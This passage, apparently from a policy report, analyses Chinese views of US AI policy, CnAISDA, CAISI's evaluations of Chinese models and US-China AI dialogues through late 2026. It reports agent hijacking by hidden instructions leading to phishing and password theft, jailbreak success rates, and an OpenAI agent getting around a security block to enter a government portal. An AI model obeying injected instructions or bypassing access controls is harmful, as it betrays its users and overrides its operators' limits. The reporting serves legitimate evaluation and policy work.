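Surveys with foreign sponsors find similar distrust. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that 83% of respondents to a spring 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center said the United States was not a friend to China. Respondents also seem to worry much more about American economic power than about American ideas. In the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, 80% of those who considered the United States a national security threat were concerned about its international economic influence, and 31% about political values such as democracy. Respondents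 to CISS's 2024 survey ranked these two concerns in the same order, which is another reason to doubt that nine in ten people fear peaceful evolution.

Distrust doesn't rule out an interest in cooperation. Although CISS's 2024 survey found the public suspicious, 48% of respondents counted scientific and technological innovation among the goals that China and the United States share. Eight months later, in December, the state newspaper Global Times surveyed 2,000 people in 16 cities. Liu and Yi (2024), in *第19次"中国人看世界"年度调查结果发布*, reported that respondents saw "boundless" (无限广阔) room for the two countries to cooperate in fields such as technology, though the newspaper may have wanted an upbeat story.

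The 2025 CISS survey is the only one of these to put export restrictions and AI risk on the same scale. Respondents rated 17 threats to China from 1 to 5. "Technological blockade and decoupling" came third with 3.28, behind strategic competition with the United States and a financial crisis. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields scored 3.05. Artificial general intelligence or superintelligence beyond human control came 13th with 2.86, ahead of nuclear war. About 44% rated the blockade a high or very high threat, against 30% for uncontrolled AI. The Chinese public, or at least the educated and online part of it, is evidently more worried about losing access to technology than about uncontrolled AI.

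### Military writers and the fear of falling behind

Chinese military specialists were writing about American AI long before chip controls existed. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study in Lancaster University's repository, covers every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in its title. The 140 articles were published between 1988 and 2022 and contain more than 800,000 characters. The researchers read them all and used software to count words. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies, as officers, defence engineers, analysts or academics.

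The writers' main fear was that China would fall behind. Two American events prompted most of the writing. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists took to be a plan to use AI to preserve American military superiority. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top player of the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote the most cited of the 140 articles, argued elsewhere in the sample that an army short of modern vehicles can buy them, and one with poor information systems can improve them over time, but an army that falls behind in AI may never catch up "because war may not give you time".

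These authors did write about American intentions. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers, above all the United States, were trying to widen the gap with potential opponents. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue made a similar accusation in 2025, of "locking in the gap", but Wang's is milder, since most armies try to stay ahead of their rivals. Writers in the same literature as Wang also treated the United States as a model. They studied American plans, borrowed American terms and urged China to learn from both. They mentioned the United States more often than all other countries combined, though 50 of the 140 articles didn't mention it at all.

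In their think-tank articles, Lu and Cai and the CICIR researchers write mostly about what Washington does to China, but the military authors covered by the study were more interested in what the Americans did well. Both groups thought China was vulnerable. The study's researchers conclude that each country's anxiety about the other is speeding up an arms race, and call this a security dilemma.

The study's findings have several limitations. The sample ends in 2022, so it predates almost all the controls described earlier. The researchers acknowledge that people who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title are mostly enthusiasts for military AI. A sceptic writing about arms control could easily choose other words. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", were rare exceptions. Defence engineers also have an interest in telling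 the state that China is behind and needs to spend more. The researchers counted how often authors named each country, not how many considered American aims hostile, so the study gives no percentage for that view.

### What AI policy documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for areas of agreement between the two countries. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line, picked out 430 passages and labelled each with the risk or policy it discussed. Two authors then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their differences by discussion.

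| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Fragility in unfamiliar conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
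| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The agreement is strongest on ordinary product quality. Agreement on dangerous capabilities is rated "moderate" despite some large differences. The question in American documents is whether a model would make it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon than an internet search would. CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry, also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a 2024 standard and removed the reference from a later one. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more in the American ones.

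That last finding is out of date. The researchers finished their analysis in June 2024, before TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework and later expanded its passages on loss of control. Much of the US evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Researchers repeating the study today might well find more Chinese documents on loss of control and fewer American ones.

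The selection rules also favour agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This sensibly avoids diplomatic posturing, but it would also exclude the Global AI Governance Initiative and its complaints. Their results therefore don't contradict the commentators who talk about containment.

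### Surveys of AI experts

There seems to be no public survey of a representative group of Chinese AI researchers or policy experts on catastrophic risk, American motives and cooperation, but there are collections of statements. Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiles public remarks by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. Some in each country worried about artificial general intelligence, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, includes Zeng Yi's warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

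These collections are good evidence that some senior Chinese scientists are concerned about extreme risks, but they can't show how common that concern is. The compilers looked for people who had spoken about these risks, and researchers who dismiss the subject have probably never given a speech about it.

The closest thing to a survey of experts is a survey of students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Those students could still think a small chance of catastrophe deserves a lot of attention, but the result is more optimistic than the quotations. According to a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, public survey data on AI in China is "relatively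 rare", which is why a study of two universities is used so often.

A much larger University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, suggests that existential threats were not a leading concern. If Chinese researchers resemble their colleagues elsewhere, Zeng and the other scientists whom foreigners often quote are more worried than most of their profession, but that is still a guess. A survey to test it would have to be anonymous. To show how Chinese researchers see American motives, it would also need separate questions about chip controls, model testing and official talks, with Washington's own explanation among the possible answers.

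## AI safety institutes and China's counterpart

Chinese hostility to chip controls is unsurprising, because they restrict China's access to chips. China's reaction to the AI safety institutes is a better guide to how far its suspicion extends, because Western governments presented the institutes as work on dangers common to all countries and invited China to the summits where the idea was developed.

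### Three summits and a network of ten

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where it and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. China's invitation was controversial, and some American officials reportedly opposed it. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the signatories also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on the safety of these models.

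Chinese representatives also attended the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the Beijing developer Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments for companies. But China did not sign the governments' statement about building a network of institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. Some Chinese experts joined individual meetings without formal membership.

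China's lack of an institute does not fully explain its absence. Elmgren and Guest point out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Kenya and Australia had none either but were still invited, and that Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. The organisers' choice of partners must therefore have played some part. China may also have held back from founding an institute. Elmgren and Guest thought Beijing would find it embarrassing to found one on a Western model and then not be invited.

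Chinese explanations of the absence are few and mostly indirect. Some scientists saw it as a gap to fill. In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a Chinese institute that could take part in the growing network. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu.

Diplomats are more likely to complain of an exclusive club. 新华网 reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that exclusive "small circles" (小圈子) in technology would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. His complaint fits both an exclusive club and a standards bloc, but he was speaking about technology in general. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue write more directly about the institutes, charging that Britain uses its own to gain influence over technology, but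 their charge concerns Britain's motives rather than China's absence.

### How CnAISDA came about

By late 2024 several Chinese organisations were competing to become the national institute. Beijing and Shanghai had each founded a local one, and the Beijing body, which called itself "Beijing-AISI", hosted a meeting with the British institute that October. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, had raised expectations by calling for a system to supervise AI safety.

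China eventually chose a coalition, so it did not have to choose among the contenders. CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025, alongside the third AI summit, in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi's special envoy. He far outranked the vice minister who went to Bletchley, although Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the government delegation as low-key.

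CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and phone number. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member, since it has little connection to AI and works mostly on industrial development. They suggest it may be there to balance the safety researchers. The Beijing and Shanghai institutes are not members, but CnAISDA lists Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute, among its experts.

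CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and to advise the government. It has no mandate to test models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in autumn 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget, though an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. The British institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

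Some CnAISDA members test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as strategic deception. CnAISDA also took over safety pledges that 17 Chinese developers had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second. None of the Chinese companies that signed the similar Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by autumn 2025.

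The same small group of researchers wrote most of these English-language accounts, so their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation.

### Development and safety in the founding text

In Chinese, CnAISDA is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But the Chinese order may just be habit, since balancing development and security is one of Xi's core messages and Chinese officials usually name the two in that order. In that case, only the English order was deliberate. CnAISDA's website launched only in English, so it was clearly meant for foreigners.

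The English and Chinese versions of the founding document differ in a similar way. In English, the founders describe countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", and in Chinese on AI *development* and safety governance (人工智能发展和安全治理). The English version proposes early warning "thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警), which doesn't commit anyone to setting a threshold. But both versions mention catastrophic and existential risks, so the founders raised their most serious concern with Chinese readers too.

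They also want the international community to be able to curb the distribution of dangerous models. (The Chinese verb, 遏制, is the word for containment, but it has its everyday sense here.) This is an awkward aim for a country whose leading developers publish their models' weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA in Paris, defended open models in a newspaper article at the time. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to detect.

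### Concern about risk or a seat at the table

There is good evidence that the founders are sincere. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Leading Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, months before any government had an institute, so they can't have been doing it to join one another's network of institutes. CnAISDA also wasn't following a trend when it launched, since France and India had announced their own counterparts a month earlier and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

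The Chinese government supported a body with a foreign audience, an English website and no power over Chinese developers, which suggests that it wanted a say in international discussions. Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' concern appears genuine, while the state probably backed the body mainly to take part in those discussions. This seems right, and the two readings are compatible because one describes the experts and the other describes the government.

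Giving CnAISDA the authority to test Chinese models before release would be a strong sign of official concern. But its lack of that authority is weaker evidence of indifference than it was in 2025, because ministries may be taking on that work. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering models from development to use. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026) reports that Wang also said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

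### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The American institute, CAISI, tests Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to evaluate the most advanced ones and to assess "adversary" AI systems. CAISI published its first results that September in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

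The largest differences were in security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they read during a task, such as an email (agent hijacking). Hijacked agents in a simulated office sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

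| Published | Model | Main technical results | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak than US models | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Followed about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
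| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested with the British institute | Completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | Not reported |

The "eight months" is the age of GPT-5, the model whose score was closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. CAISI (2026) calculated the scores with a statistical method borrowed from school examinations, treating each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, then put the abilities on a scale where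 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times higher.

V4 is level with American models only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. Much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. A private test is harder to prepare for, which favours CAISI's estimate, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. But outsiders can't check a private test, so Chinese engineers have to trust a foreign government's result.

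The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made the result sound worse for China. It reported that Chinese models were losing ground, whereas CAISI described a US lead of roughly eight months as normal. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the gap at about six months.

That assessment's security findings were also mixed, whereas those in the first DeepSeek report had all been bad. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it build software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The comparison is not quite equal, because CAISI tested the American models as online services with their companies' extra filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights. CAISI acknowledges that Zhipu's own service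 might do better, though anyone who wanted to misuse GLM-5.2 could also download the weights.

The joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts, which shows it can break into a small, weakly defended network without help.

### Chinese replies and the problem of political content

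Neither Chinese ministries nor the companies appear to have answered these findings in detail. The nearest official statements respond to a different accusation, made in September 2026, when several US agencies alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had distilled American models on an industrial scale. The commerce ministry called the allegation groundless and accused Washington of "technological hegemony" and double standards (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded more mildly, saying that she had not read the reports and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*, 2026).

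The commerce ministry's defence was that every developer uses distillation. That argument would not work against CAISI's security findings, because a model that sends phishing emails for an attacker is a problem for its users even if other models have the same weakness. The companies have not responded, so there is no published Chinese rebuttal of CAISI's numbers, but their silence doesn't mean that they accept the findings.

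At a CnAISDA meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, Yao came closest to giving a Chinese scientist's view of foreign testing. He said that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The institute's account doesn't mention CAISI, but PortBench would not meet these criteria.

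The political results are harder for a Chinese reader to accept than the security results. Any government could agree on whether an agent sent a phishing email, but to score political content, CAISI first had to decide which statements were misleading party narratives. A school or newspaper that uses the model would still want to know the political results, and CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was far more censored in Chinese than in English is useful to anyone choosing a model.

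Chinese regulation requires developers to prevent politically sensitive output, so the political behavior that CAISI counts as a defect in DeepSeek's models is legal compliance in China. DeepSeek can fix its models' vulnerability to hijacking, but it can't do much about their political score without risking trouble with its own regulator. Chinese testers, including CAICT, also mix security with political content.

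The way American officials announced the first report made a neutral reception even less likely. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the chip controls, introduced it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that treated the security flaws and the party narratives as a single complaint about Chinese models. A DeepSeek engineer could still have learned from the hijacking results, but most Chinese readers would reasonably have taken the whole report as an advertisement for American products.

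The 2026 reports have no political section and credit Chinese models with some strengths, which makes them much closer to something a Chinese security team could use. Chinese readers would probably be more receptive to CAISI if it kept publishing its technical findings separately from political material.

### New names and contact in late 2026

Both Western institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The network has since dropped the word too, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. CnAISDA's English name still includes "safety".

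The name changes seem to have attracted little comment in China. The British change from "safety" to "security" is almost invisible in Chinese because *anquan* means both. The American change is clear in Chinese, and it fits Chinese scholars' existing complaints that the Trump administration neglects AI safety and that Washington wants to write the world's standards. Lutnick supported the second complaint when he said that the Commerce Department would ensure American leadership in AI partly by "setting the standards".

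CnAISDA has continued to seek foreign partners. More than 70 people attended its July 2026 meeting, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. It isn't clear whether anyone from CAISI or the British institute was there. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's members, on the Entity List. The listing doesn't forbid Americans from talking to BAAI, but it makes technical work with BAAI legally risky for them. Singapore has been freer to cooperate and has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing.

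Other contact does not go through the institutes. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, which is not a CnAISDA member, briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. The two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI the month before. In November, Wang Ruomeng called for countries to coordinate when they disclose vulnerabilities and to build trust in one another's AI systems.

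CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both use Inspect, free testing software from the British institute, so they could compare methods without sharing a model or signing an agreement. There is no public sign so far of a joint test by Chinese and Western testers. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, within about a week of the Shanghai meeting, and published the results under only their own names.

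## Official and unofficial AI dialogues

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI in at least six meetings since May 2024. Comparing the two governments' readouts and later remarks shows what each government wanted its audience to notice, and which supposed agreements only one of the two has acknowledged.

Every kind of account of these talks has gaps. A White House fact sheet lists results for American readers, so it usually omits subjects that produced no deal. A Chinese readout gives Xi's remarks at length, then paraphrases the other leader's, mostly without that leader's objections. American officials give more detail in interviews, but Beijing has not agreed to their wording.

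| Meeting | Only in American accounts | Only in Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Misuse of AI, including by China | Objection to US restrictions, including chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | No major point on AI | Xi's criticism of "small yard, high fence" |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan to keep models from non-state actors, mentioned in an interview | A formal announcement of government talks on AI |
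| New York, September 2026 | A proposed alert system for AI incidents | The label "first dialogue" under the trade mechanism |
| Washington, September 2026 | An agreement to say "super intelligence" | Xi's call for the two countries not to guard against each other |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | An agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship |

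### Geneva and the chip controls

The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to it when they met near San Francisco the previous November. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' readouts. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", while Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats usually use "candid" to indicate disagreement.

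American officials said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, but gave no details. Geopolitechs suggests they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Chinese officials said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including the chip controls. They also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which Washington did not endorse.

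Beijing doesn't seem to have explained why it raised chips at a meeting about AI risk, but the make-up of its delegation may explain it. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Diplomats who manage the whole relationship with Washington would naturally raise China's largest complaint about American AI policy, whatever the agenda.

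China's official position also left its delegation little choice but to raise chip restrictions. Seven months earlier, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing had described technology restrictions as a problem of AI governance. Discussing governance without mentioning chips would have meant accepting Washington's view that safety and export controls are separate subjects. Publishing the complaint was also useful because it showed Chinese readers and other governments that Beijing had stood up for itself.

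Later accounts of the Geneva meeting differ even on its topic. Brookings describes a meeting focused on military uses of AI. CCTV's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a state television feature from October, lists technological risks and global governance among the topics but omits the chip complaint that Beijing had publicised at the time of the meeting. The feature gives the meeting only one sentence, so the omission may mean nothing, but it is consistent with Beijing's presentation of the dialogue as a success when the feature came out.

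No second round followed under Biden. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that helped lead it survived the change of president.

### The nuclear statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. CCTV reported in Chinese that the two leaders confirmed they should keep such decisions under human control (维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定). Both accounts also included a promise to develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. The two accounts match more closely than any others in the series, presumably because the two sides negotiated the exact words.

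The accounts of the meeting differ on broader technology issues. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Biden that "small yard, high fence" was not how a major country should behave. Beijing was evidently willing to make a specific promise about AI while complaining about the controls.

In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the software that might warn a president of an incoming missile or recommend a response. It does not provide for inspections. Neither government had to give anything up to agree to it, because neither had publicly proposed to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

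### Why chips were missing from the Beijing summit

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results of Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, and the two governments would set up boards on trade and investment. The fact sheet does not mention AI or chips.

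On 19 May China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to government talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side confirmed this only in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more definite, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers" would start talking.

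MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) calls the absence of chip controls from the summit notable and attributes it partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting relief from them. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 fits this explanation, and asking for better chips would have weakened its message of self-reliance.

There may have been other reasons. Both presidents wanted a friendly summit, and chips were the subject most likely to spoil it. China also had more bargaining power than in 2024. The American fact sheet covers Chinese export controls, not American ones, and records Beijing's promise to address American concerns about rare earth shortages and restrictions on processing equipment.

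The published results don't mention chips, but companies and officials could still have discussed sales without either government recording it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wasn't on the White House's first list of business leaders for the trip. Fudan University's AI governance centre says he boarded the president's plane when it stopped in Alaska to refuel, which set off speculation about a deal on chips.

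### One agreement under two names

Talks resumed in New York in September 2026, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. In Geneva, the foreign ministry had led the Chinese side, and the White House and State Department had led the American side.

Beijing disclosed little about the talks. The commerce ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, called them the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. CCTV's report of the same briefing names the two leaders of the AI talks but gives no details of what they discussed. American accounts provided some more detail. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident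 channel*, reports that Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Moving AI to the trade talks gave it more senior negotiators and regular meetings. It also put AI risk in front of officials who bargain over tariffs and export restrictions, so either government could more easily demand a concession on another issue in return for progress on AI risk. He Yadong's list of trade topics did not include chip controls.

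Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced their agreement on AI within a day of each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
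| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The sentences are so alike that officials almost certainly negotiated one text, and each government then inserted its own term. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Nothing in the Chinese texts supports this. The State Council and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both used "AI". CCTV treated the new name as an American matter, telling viewers that Trump had ordered the US government to adopt it on 29 September, after Xi had left.

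In Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence", so Beijing will print the second phrase as Trump's but doesn't use it itself. Chinese officials may have told the Americans they could call the dialogue whatever they liked, and the White House may have presented this as an agreement.

The two names probably describe the same agenda. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for all AI, but the word normally means a system far more capable than any human, so an English reader might think Washington had persuaded Beijing to discuss such systems. Under either name, the two governments could discuss superhuman systems or a faulty chatbot, and neither text prioritizes either topic.

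The accounts of the presidents' conversation differ more in substance. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi says that the two countries should each develop their strengths "rather than guard against each other" (而不是相互设防). This is probably a mild reference to American technology controls, though he does not mention chips. He also calls for joint action against the misuse of AI and for continued human control. The readout presents Trump as supporting dialogue and closer cooperation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions his reluctance to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, which the readout omits. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", but China has asked since 2023 for the United Nations to have a greater role.

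### What the incident channel would carry

An incident channel is a fixed way for one government to warn the other that an AI system has done, or may soon do, something dangerous. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

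Neither government has defined an incident. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The standard message that Qi Haotian proposed would settle some of these questions, but there is no sign that the governments have adopted it.

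Two incidents that CCTV described to its viewers show why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data got around a security block and entered a government portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have used a government channel to report the breach before August, because OpenAI had not yet discovered it. The channel would need rules for companies as well as officials.

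The other case was military. According to CNN, a chatbot led American analysts to report that an ordinary merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board it when an officer checked the report and found the mistake. A Chinese commander watching such an operation might want an explanation quickly, but Washington might not want to admit that software had misled its navy. Neither government's text settles whether this would count.

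It isn't clear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. A month later, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Bessent's account is more likely to be accurate because he took part in the negotiations and Rudd did not.

The comparison with the Cold War hotline, which both countries' media have made, can therefore mislead, because that line had equipment and operators at each end. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments separately agreed at the summit to speed up work on military communication.

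### Shenzhen and the missing round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which he called very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him stating two different rules. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start an attack.

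The Chinese readout doesn't confirm either version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's text, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Beijing has used almost the same phrase since the 2023 Initiative, where it applied to AI in general. The text attributes the statement about human control to Xi alone and contains nothing on military decisions. In the same text, Trump asks for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

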